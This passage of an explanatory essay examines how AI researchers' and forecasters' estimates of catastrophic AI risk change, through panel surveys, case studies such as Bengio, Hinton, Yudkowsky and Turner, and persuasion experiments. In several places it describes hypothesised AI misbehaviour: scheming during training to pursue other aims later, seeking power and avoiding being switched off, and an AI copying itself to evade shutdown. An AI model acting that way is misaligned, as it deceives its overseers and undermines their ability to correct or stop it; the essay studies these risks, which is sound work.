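Panels also lose members. Zhang and colleagues' 49 matched researchers were only 14% of the people who had answered in 2016. If we treat the forecast dates as simple averages, the 49 moved their forecasts 14 years later. An average shift of just 2.3 years earlier among the other 303 would have cancelled this out. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel retains a much larger share of its members, but at least a quarter of its over 300 experts and about 60 superforecasters are missing from the matched comparison.

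Some of the people missing from follow-up surveys still work in the field but have tired of answering surveys. Others have left the field, and they matter most for determining whether researchers changed their minds or whether those with certain views were more likely to leave. A survey that finds researchers through their recent publications excludes people who have left by design. Recontacting earlier respondents can reach them, but only if their email addresses still work, and university and company addresses often stop working when people leave those institutions.

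Suppose a safety researcher puts the risk from AI at 20% in 2024, leaves the field in 2026, and puts the risk at 8% in 2027. She may have become less worried and left for that reason. Or she may have left for better pay while still putting the risk at 20%, and become less worried once she no longer spent her days with worried people. Surveys in 2024 and 2027 alone would give the same two numbers in both cases, but yearly surveys could show whether her estimate fell before or after she left.

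A fall after she left would suggest socialization, though not conclusively, because leavers lose their colleagues but keep the evidence they have already seen. They also stop seeing the field's newest results, and they may prefer to think they gave up nothing important. It would help to know what they had read since leaving, and whether people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's job in another city, changed similarly.

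People who leave the field may be more worried than those who stay, or less. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he was too worried to stay, while others presumably leave safety work because they have stopped worrying. If equal numbers left for each reason, the average level of worry among those who remained might not change, even though the field had lost its most and least worried members and the rest agreed with one another more than before.

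Keeping in touch with people who leave the field mostly takes preparation. In the first survey, researchers can ask for a personal email address and permission to look up later jobs. They can then offer people who have left a higher payment for answering only two or three questions. Some will still not reply. If people who answered only after several reminders changed their views more than those who answered at once, the people who never answered probably changed even more.

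## Reading accounts of people who changed their minds

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has written about how his view of AI risk changed, though no panel survey asked him about it before and after ChatGPT. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023, he described coming to fear a technology he had spent his career building. Other researchers have also published accounts of a conversion (coming to believe that advanced AI poses a catastrophic risk) or a deconversion (moving away from that belief). These accounts give reasons, which surveys rarely do, but people write them after changing their minds and usually want to persuade someone.

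Six questions help with any such account:

1. What did the person say in a dated source before the change?
2. When did the view change?
3. What does the person say changed it?
4. Could people outside the field see the same evidence?
5. Did the person gain new colleagues before the change or after it?
6. What did the person stand to gain or lose?

A source written at the time of the change guards against ordinary errors of memory. If people outside the field could see the same evidence, some of the change may be a period effect, meaning a shift that happened across the wider population at that time. Colleagues a researcher met only after changing her mind can't have caused the change, though they may have strengthened it. Self-interest is a poor explanation for a change that loses someone money or damages their reputation.

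People's earlier statements sometimes show that they changed their minds less than a news account suggests. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (September 2026) described the safety researcher Paul Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and turn out safe, who now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. But Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, reported that Christiano had already put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead at 10% to 20%. He seems to have changed his view of how soon the danger will come. He gave the new warning while announcing that he was joining the safety team at OpenAI's non-profit, so we can't easily tell whether the belief or the new colleagues came first.

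### Three moves towards concern

Eliezer Yudkowsky is now one of the best-known people arguing that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would kill everyone, but he began by trying to bring it about sooner. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he first published in 1996, at 17, he wrote that reaching superhuman intelligence as fast as possible was his temporary definition of good. In 2000 he co-founded the organization that later became MIRI, aiming to build such a system.

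Yudkowsky explained his change of mind in a series of blog posts, many from 2008. In *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby date the events to roughly 2000 to 2003. By his account, he had assumed that a superintelligence would work out what was right and then do it. As a precaution in case it didn't, he started thinking about how to give an AI good goals, and the more he worked on that, the less he could defend the assumption. His *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) fits this account, since by then he thought designers had to build benevolence into an AI but was still eager to build one.

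No event like the release of ChatGPT happened in those years, so a period effect is an unlikely explanation. Outsiders could have followed the same reasoning. AI safety hardly existed as a profession, so he had little chance to absorb the view from it, although he argued constantly with other futurists online. He had to abandon his institute's original plan but remained its leading thinker, so he gave up less by changing his mind than it might appear.

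Selection at entry still explains part of his present view. At 17 he already believed that superintelligence was coming and mattered more than anything else, and he has never abandoned that belief. He changed his mind about whether the result would be good or bad.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but no longer thought so. *The Doomsday Invention*, Raffi Khatchadourian's November 2015 *New Yorker* profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, supports his memory. It quotes Hinton as expecting no such AI before 2070, then 55 years away.

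The profile also shows that Hinton was already pessimistic in 2015, when he placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless" and expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. He pointed out that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. He was still making that point in late 2024 when, according to Madhyamam Online, he raised his estimate of the chance of human extinction within 30 years from 10% to between 10% and 20%. In 2023, therefore, he mainly changed his mind about the timeline. He already thought a smarter machine would be hard to control, but had expected that to be a problem for later generations.

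Hinton gave several reasons for his new timeline. One was that PaLM, a Google model, could explain why a joke was funny. Another was a comparison between computers and brains, which he made in a talk in Cambridge that May. In Bengio's summary of the talk, computers calculate exactly, and copies of a model can share what they have learned at enormous speed, while speech carries only about 39 bits per second. Outsiders could assess this comparison, and Google had published examples of PaLM explaining jokes. Hinton changed his mind before he left Google, so new colleagues elsewhere can't explain the change. At 75 he could easily leave his job, but he was also casting doubt on his life's work.

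Bengio gives the fullest account of the three, and he too left a record of his earlier view. In a January 2016 interview headed *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, he told *MIT Technology Review* that some people were grossly overestimating the progress of AI. He later read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He says he followed the argument intellectually but still believed that AI research was good for society.

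Bengio says the argument did not persuade him then because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to benefit a great deal before any danger arose. He also thought human-level AI would probably work quite differently from existing systems, which would make it hard to design safeguards in advance. All of these reasons become much weaker if human-level AI is only a few years away. He adds that psychology played a part, because people want to believe their work does good, and that he had been "looking the other way".

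When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two it had begun to impress him, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning. By August 2023 he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. His fear of the consequences grew over the same winter and spring, and he signed an open letter urging caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. By his account, he read more about AI safety after this and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

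Anyone could try ChatGPT, so part of Bengio's change was probably a period effect. But he had spent over two years on a method for giving neural networks the kind of deliberate reasoning they seemed to lack, and he had argued in his papers that some ingredient was missing. GPT-4 had probably improved mainly through more computing power and more or better data. A dentist using it that spring saw the same answers, but she had no published argument about AI for them to contradict. This looks like learning, in which an expert can infer more than other people from the same public evidence.

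Socialization is harder to rule out. In his essay, Bengio thanks David Krueger, who had worried about AI risk years earlier as a doctoral student at Bengio's institute. Having a worried colleague nearby had therefore not been enough to convert Bengio. But Hinton, a colleague of several decades, was changing his mind in the same months, and Bengio cites Hinton's argument, so we shouldn't count the two as independent conversions. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, had access to the same models and went on dismissing the danger. He worked for Meta at the time, but we can't tell from three people whether that mattered.

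Bengio does not seem to have wanted to conclude that catastrophic AI risks are worth worrying about. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he writes, "I would really like to be convinced that we need not worry." He gained a prominent role in international work on AI safety only after he had changed his mind.

People who don't work in AI have changed their minds in the same way. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the historian Bregman (2026) recalls thinking that young researchers who devoted their careers to rogue AI were wasting their talent. He now trusts the worried experts because they have forecast AI progress better than the critics he used to believe. His case suggests that people can change their minds this way without entering the field, but he relied on other people's forecasting records, whereas Bengio was comparing AI systems with his own research.

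### Moves away from concern

Cases of people becoming less worried about AI are harder to document. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, estimated the chance of doom at around 5% in March 2023 while objecting to Yudkowsky's arguments. Late that year, in *AI is easy to control*, he and Nora Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argued that developers can inspect and adjust an AI's inner workings in ways nobody can with a human brain.

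If both figures describe Pope's view of the same event, his odds fell by a factor of about five in under a year. But "doom" may include disasters other than a takeover, and he stated the second figure jointly with someone else. Even 5% is no higher than the median AI researcher's answer in 2023, so neither figure shows that Pope was ever unusually worried. Belrose's essays with him explain her position but don't record an earlier, more worried one. On that evidence, we can call her a critic of the arguments for AI risk but not a deconvert.

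Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, changed his mind about both timelines and risk, and the first change seems to give more reason to worry about AI while the second seems to give less. In 2022 he and a colleague offered to bet against people who expected very rapid progress in AI. In March 2023 he published *Conceding a short timelines bet early* because he thought he would almost certainly lose. Seven months later, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he argued that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. He took this as evidence that specifying human values for a machine was easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected. They replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values and had doubted only that it would care about them.

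Barnett gave a reason to be less concerned, but neither post gives both an earlier and a later estimate of risk, so we can't say how far he moved. In 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and he now has a financial interest in rapid AI progress. But he had published his argument about GPT-4 about 18 months earlier, so the company can't have led him to make it unless he was already planning something similar.

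### Alex Turner's revisions

Alex Turner has moved in both directions. As a doctoral student, he proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) that, in certain simplified environments, most goals make it optimal for an AI to keep its options open, for example by avoiding being switched off. Many people took this as mathematical support for the fear that AI would try to gain control. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024; "x-risk" means existential risk), Turner rejected much of the reasoning behind that fear. On his website, turntrout, he writes that he misdirected thousands of hours into such theorems and is "now more optimistic".

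He mainly criticized a counting argument about scheming, where an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The argument is that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, while a well-behaved AI needs a fairly specific one. On this view, there are more possible schemers than well-behaved AIs, so we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Turner took his reply from a draft by Belrose and Pope, which uses the example of a neural network trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs, and the network is trained on the answers to only 992 of them. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gives wrong answers for most of the other pairs, so by the same counting argument the network should fail on new sums. But networks trained this way do learn to answer new sums, so counting the possible functions doesn't show which one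 training will find.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that his argument had always been about the number of settings of a network's internal parameters that would produce a schemer, not the number of functions. Turner replied that nobody understands those settings well enough to count them. Outsiders can judge this dispute for themselves, so Turner's stated trigger for changing his mind is easier to assess than most.

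Turner's deconversion also had a social side. He wrote the essay for a retreat and thanks people there for dozens of conversations. He and Pope had earlier developed a theory of how values form, and the Belrose and Pope draft inspired the essay. Counting Turner, Pope and Belrose as three independent cases of people finding the arguments weak would overstate the evidence, because they had influenced one another.

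By the autumn of 2026, Turner sounded much more worried. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* describes a recording by the Indian broadcaster NDTV in which he gives a one-in-three chance that AI kills humanity within ten years. He called the figure an intuitive judgment based on his experience in AI safety. He had given roughly the same chance of an AI takeover in a *Guardian* essay that September, but a takeover is a different event, and he set no time limit in that passage.

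He may not have changed his mind about the arguments as much as these statements suggest. The 2024 essay explicitly left out AI that companies deliberately train to act on its own, and Turner listed several dangers that still worried him, including people turning AI systems into agents and giving them large projects. When a reader asked about long, intensive training of powerful systems to pursue outcomes, he agreed that it could be a very bad idea. Since then, companies have done much more training on long tasks to produce AI agents.

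Suppose that in 2024 he gave a 40% chance that companies would train AI in the dangerous way, a 35% chance of catastrophe if they did, and a 1% chance if they didn't. His estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have been about 15%. If he later became 95% sure that companies were doing so, his estimate would rise to about 33%, even though he still thought the counting argument was worthless. These numbers are invented. He gave no probability in the 2024 essay, so we can't calculate how far he actually moved.

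### Changing jobs and changing beliefs

Journalists often report a resignation as a change of mind. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly" and that both were gambling with people's lives. He had worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data. TechSpot reports that he joined OpenAI in July 2023 and moved to Anthropic in July 2026, though other reporting implies that he moved somewhat earlier.

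His statement includes how long he worked at the two companies but not when he became worried. He could have feared extinction before he joined OpenAI and hoped to make things better from inside, or he could have become afraid because of something he saw there. Only the second would be a conversion inside the field, and we would need a statement from 2023 or earlier to tell which happened.

Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but he kept his job at Anthropic. Jakob Pachocki published his concerns the same week while leading research at OpenAI. People who agree about the risk can disagree about whether staying at a company reduces it, so we can't infer what someone believes about the risk from whether they resign.

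Joe Carlsmith moved in the other direction, from the funder Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and by the following year he had raised it to over 10%. He was at Open Philanthropy throughout, so the clearest change in his beliefs came without a change of employer. He was not noticeably less worried when he moved to Anthropic in 2025. His post announcing the move still gave a double-digit probability that the technology built by companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future.

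Turner's departure from Google DeepMind is also easy to misread. In July, he wrote in his newsletter, turntrout, that he left over a deal to sell AI to the military. He had spent months trying to stop Google from selling it without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Over 250 colleagues signed his petition, and he drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules, but Google signed the deal anyway. His post does not mention extinction. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* reports that he left in June over concerns similar to Coxon's. Turner's own account is better evidence of why he left, because he gave it before Coxon's resignation had drawn attention to extinction.

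### How converts retell their past

Sociologists of religion have long studied why converts' stories resemble one another. In *Accounting for Conversion* (1978), James Beckford examined how Jehovah's Witnesses described joining the movement. They tended to describe gradual study and effort and seldom mentioned a sudden revelation, which matched what their organization taught about how people come to the truth.

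In *The Convert as a Social Type* (1983), David Snow and Richard Machalek called the underlying process biographical reconstruction. A convert discards some parts of the past and reinterprets others in light of the new belief, so that an ordinary job becomes a period of blindness or a chance meeting becomes a turning point. In a 1984 review, they concluded that scholars should explain converts' accounts rather than take them as direct evidence of what caused the conversion.

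Researchers, like Witnesses, know what a respectable change of mind should look like. Scientists are supposed to follow the evidence, and Yudkowsky's readers particularly admire people who admit their mistakes. A researcher who became worried because her friends were worried would probably describe the papers they gave her. She might be sincere, but her account would make socialization look like learning. What people say changed their minds is therefore weak evidence for telling learning from socialization, and the order of events is usually more informative.

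Other people's retellings can also make a change look neater than it was. You On AI's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* attributes Yudkowsky's conversion to "thinking the problem through to its end", but he titled one of his own posts "Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth", which suggests a slower, more reluctant process. TIME reports that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction when he encountered ChatGPT, but in his own essay he describes first looking for faults and then changing his mind over several months. *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks* repeats a BBC report that he felt "lost" over his life's work, a statement he denies making.

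A reconstructed story can still be true, as Hinton's account of his old timeline is. But someone who read only his 2023 interviews could easily imagine that he was once optimistic about superintelligence.

### Who publishes, and how much a case can prove

The people whose stories we know are unusual, because newspapers will report that Hinton has changed his mind but not that an unknown engineer has. One famous story also makes journalists more interested in the next one like it. Coxon's resignation post set off what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls an online panic, and about a week later Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, was in the news with a similar warning. The Express Tribune's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026) presents him as joining others who had already spoken.

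Contracts can also keep people quiet. Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (*Vox*, 2024) that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Someone who becomes worried also has an obvious reason to say so, since a warning might help, but someone who stops worrying may take another job without mentioning it.

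Suppose that among 1,000 researchers, 50 become much more worried and 100 become much less worried. If a fifth of the first group and a fiftieth of the second publish their stories, we will read ten accounts of becoming more worried and two of becoming less worried. Becoming more worried will seem five times as common as becoming less worried, when it is really half as common. We also won't read about researchers whose views never changed, because they have no story to publish.

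Individual cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. Bengio's case, for example, disproves the claim that every worried AI researcher was already worried on entering the field. He had worked in AI since 1986 and publicly played down its progress in 2016, so selection at entry cannot explain his present fear. It also cannot explain Yudkowsky's expectation of disaster or Hinton's shorter timeline.

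But we can't tell from these cases how common such changes are. Even forty well-documented converts would equal only 1.4% of the number of researchers who answered the 2023 survey. To estimate how often people convert, someone would have to choose the researchers before knowing whether they had changed their minds, for example by taking everyone who spoke about AI risk at a 2015 conference and looking up what each believes now.

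| Person | Earlier view | Later view | Stated reason, and whether outsiders could assess it | Colleagues or employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 1996: reach superintelligence as fast as possible | By 2003: it would be disastrous by default | His own reasoning about AI goals; yes | Stayed at his own institute |
| Hinton | 2015: pessimistic, but not before 2070 | 2023: much sooner | PaLM, and advantages of digital computers; largely | Left Google afterwards |
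| Bengio | 2016: people overestimate AI progress | 2023: human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, and catastrophe possible | ChatGPT and GPT-4; yes, but they meant more to an expert | Hinton changed at about the same time |
| Pope | March 2023: about 5% chance of doom | Late 2023: about 1% chance of takeover | Developers can inspect and adjust AI; partly | Wrote with Belrose |
| Belrose | No earlier, more worried view documented here | Late 2023: about 1% chance of takeover | Same as Pope | Wrote with Pope |
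| Barnett | 2022: bet against very rapid progress | 2023: faster progress, but values easier to specify | GPT-4; yes | Co-founded Mechanize in 2025 |
| Turner, 2024 | 2021: theorems about power-seeking | More optimistic | Flaws in the counting argument; yes | Already working with Pope |
| Turner, 2026 | 2024: more optimistic, no number given | One in three | Experience in AI safety; only partly | Had left Google DeepMind over military AI |
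| Coxon | Unknown | 2026: AI could kill everyone | Companies' conduct; only partly | Left Anthropic |
| Carlsmith | 2021: about 5% by 2070 | 2022: over 10%; 2025: still in double digits | Not examined here | Joined Anthropic in 2025, after his estimate rose |

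## Testing whether arguments and evidence change minds

Bengio understood Stuart Russell's argument about AI risk when he read it in draft, but he changed his mind only after ChatGPT came out. Experiments can test whether arguments usually have so little effect, which we can't learn from one person's experience. If safety researchers are more worried than other people because they have heard better arguments, outsiders who hear the same arguments should move towards their views.

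In a good test, experimenters would explain the arguments to a random half of a group of computer scientists, talk to the other half for just as long about something else, and question everyone again months later. The closest studies each lack at least one of these parts.

### Ninety-seven conversations

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading AI conferences in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. Most were early in their careers. They included 45 students (38 of them doctoral), 8 postdocs, 10 assistant professors and 5 higher-ranked professors, and most of the others had research or engineering jobs. About 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

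Gates asked them to imagine an AI that could run a company, then gave them two arguments. The first was that the AI would fail to pursue exactly what its designers intended, because nobody knows how to turn human values into mathematics that a machine can optimize. The second was that it would have an incentive to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve its goals once it is off. At some point in the conversation, 55 people accepted the first argument and 55 accepted the second. Those who objected often said that designers would not give an AI such goals, or that people would test and supervise it.

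Because Gates explained the arguments to everyone, we can see how researchers who were new to them responded. Of the 57 or so who had never heard of AI alignment, 30 accepted the argument about intentions. That is just over half, compared with a little under two-thirds of those who had heard of alignment. Many researchers therefore found the argument sound as soon as they heard it. But nearly half of those new to alignment didn't accept it, so unfamiliarity can't be the only reason researchers reject it.

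At the end of July, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new in their work. Almost none of those 12 had heard of AI alignment before the interview.

*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) suggests that people established in their careers are harder to persuade. The follow-up doesn't confirm this impression, because neither a researcher's rank nor years since starting a PhD was significantly related to reporting a lasting effect. But with only 82 replies, the follow-up could easily have missed a modest difference.

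The follow-up question did not cover which way people's beliefs had moved, so a researcher who came away thinking the case for AI risk was weaker than she had supposed could truthfully answer yes. Among people who had accepted the argument about intentions, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of the others. For some of them, the lasting effect may just have been a new interest in the question.

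There was also no comparison group. If a third of researchers would report a lasting effect after any long, friendly conversation about the future of AI, the arguments about risk would explain only about 18 of the 51 percentage points. Some interviewees may also have credited the interview with a change that came from the news, since Google announced PaLM, the model that impressed Hinton, in April 2022.

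The transcripts provide evidence that doesn't depend on memory. Thirty people said at some point that AI of this kind would never exist, but nine of them also estimated when it might arrive. Gates and a colleague checked four of those nine transcripts and found that the estimate came after the denial, which suggests that some people reconsidered within the hour. They may have found the case convincing or wanted to give a sympathetic interviewer an answer.

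Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% of the conference researchers replied to the invitation. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, so it probably didn't attract people who were already worried. But Gates thinks the sample was biased towards friendly, sociable people and people who wanted the payment, and friendly people may also be more willing to say that a conversation changed them. Gates compares the interviews to therapy, where the relationship between two people affects how open they are, separately from the arguments. An experiment would therefore need the same interviewer to talk to both groups.

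### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of audience surveys from before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

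The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

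People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We should expect roughly this if people learn from arguments, because an argument can only be new to someone once. We should also expect it if newcomers are more easily swayed by a confident speaker. Everyone answered the second survey in the same room, right after hearing him, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher numbers even though the poll was anonymous. The study had no control group, nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, and the speaker helped write up the results.

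Before the talk, people who knew little about the subject were about as worried as the self-described experts. Afterwards, they were more worried than the experts. If they had been learning what the experts already knew, we would expect their estimates to stay close to the experts'. They may have overshot because they had heard one side at greater length, as in the earlier example of a person who hears eight worrying arguments and two reassuring ones. But there were only ten self-described experts, and only two of them changed their answers.

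This audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and was already far more worried than the AI researchers in the 2023 survey, so the result is weak evidence of how a typical computer scientist would respond.

### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to look for a link between knowledge and concern. They were about a tenth of the people he had emailed. Most were academics, and about 9% were safety researchers, most of whom he found through the fellowship programme that funded his study.

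Field asked how much people agreed with nine statements about AI and found their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think future AI systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off if they behaved badly, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

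People in the "tool" cluster knew less about AI safety. Field asked about scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew this term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The less familiar people were with it, the more they tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated.

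Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. On this reading, learning about the research causes concern, so a sceptical engineer who learned why an AI might resist being switched off would start to worry.

But concern about AI could also lead people to read safety research. In Field's survey, 42% of people agreed that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Someone who believes that has less reason to read papers about scalable oversight than a colleague who expects such AI within ten years, so their difference in opinion could explain their difference in knowledge.

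Enjoying abstract arguments about systems that don't exist yet may make people more likely both to read about AI safety and to find the arguments convincing. Field cites the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from present systems and their faults, and a philosophical one, which reasons about very advanced systems. The more concerned experts in the survey were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, which fits this explanation. But a sceptic could equally argue from the same result that concern comes from not knowing enough machine learning.

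That trait could be a person's job. Suppose that out of 100 experts, 10 are safety researchers, all of whom know a term and reject the claim that the risks are overstated. Only 10 of the other 90 know the term, and half of the 90 accept the claim, whether or not they know the term. Overall, 5 of the 20 people who know the term (25%) accept the claim, compared with 40 of the 80 who don't know it (50%). Knowledge and concern seem to go together, although they are unrelated among the 90 who aren't safety researchers. The safety researchers in Field's sample did know more of these terms and were much more concerned than the rest, so it would help to repeat his analysis without them.

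The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the view that catastrophic risks are overstated is also small (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. People can know the idea without knowing the term. Most of Field's experts were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means.

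*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found the same link between thought and worry in AI Impacts' 2022 data that Grace and colleagues found in 2023, but all three explanations predict this link.

Field's survey did include an experiment that could separate them. He randomly assigned people to read one of four short passages and asked for their opinions before and after. The first was by Stuart Russell, the second was a warning about new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the third was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, the control, was a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. If knowledge causes concern, the first three should have raised concern more than the fourth.

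Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field found no clear effect of any of them, and people responded to the control article much as they did to the warnings. This is weak evidence against learning because the experiment was small. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. If people's answers before and after were correlated at 0.8, an experiment of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 points or more between two passages on the five-point scale. Academics and safety researchers differed by 1.7 points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, so a passage could have closed a third of that gap without Field reliably detecting it. It would also be surprising if five minutes of reading had the effect that years of study are supposed to have.

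### Four months of debate

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people much longer. According to Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast various threats to humanity in four stages between June and October 2022. The organizers rewarded them for sharing persuasive arguments. The estimates of extinction risk given earlier for AI experts and superforecasters came from this tournament. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

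Some readers thought the test was unfair. Participants had many other questions to answer, and their activity seemed to decline as the tournament went on. The writer Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that even a smart person would need more time to absorb them. Others complained that few of the experts knew much about machine learning.

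Both groups also underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that level in 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved on a set of benchmarks.

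The experts' forecasts about the Olympiad were closer, which is a reason to give their views on AI progress more weight. This doesn't show who was right about extinction, because the two groups often agreed about AI in the near future and still disagreed about the danger. Four months of discussion also hadn't corrected the groups' mistaken expectation of slow progress, because both sides shared it.

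### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

For the sceptical side, they chose 11 people from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. For the concerned side, they looked for safety researchers and other researchers with a good knowledge of AI who were likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the people on the concerned side.

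The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century in human history. They also questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarize each other's views. Between calls they debated online, and moderators stepped in when discussions became combative.

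They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers should change someone's estimate of the danger. Participants and organizers suggested about 250, and everyone made forecasts on the best 33.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
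| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median chance that AI will outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Median date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Median chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

In percentage points, the gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, and nearly all of that change came from the concerned group. In log-odds, it shrank by only about 8%. Even the smaller figure probably overstates the effect of the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4, which they could have learned from the news without hearing the arguments. Only one cited something like a new argument, which was a better understanding of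 how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

The sceptics' estimates did not move in a consistent direction. Six raised theirs, one of them only to correct a typing error, and four lowered theirs. The median rose slightly, but the mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

### Why they moved so little

Rosenberg and colleagues first considered whether the two sides had simply misunderstood each other. They asked everyone to list the best arguments for each side, and the lists largely matched. For example, sceptics said that killing every human would be very hard and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical, and concerned participants named the same points when summarizing the sceptics' case. Most people on each side were also satisfied with their opponents. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding, but allow that there may be a deeper understanding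 that takes longer to reach.

Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to shrink their 22.7-percentage-point gap by only 1.2 points.

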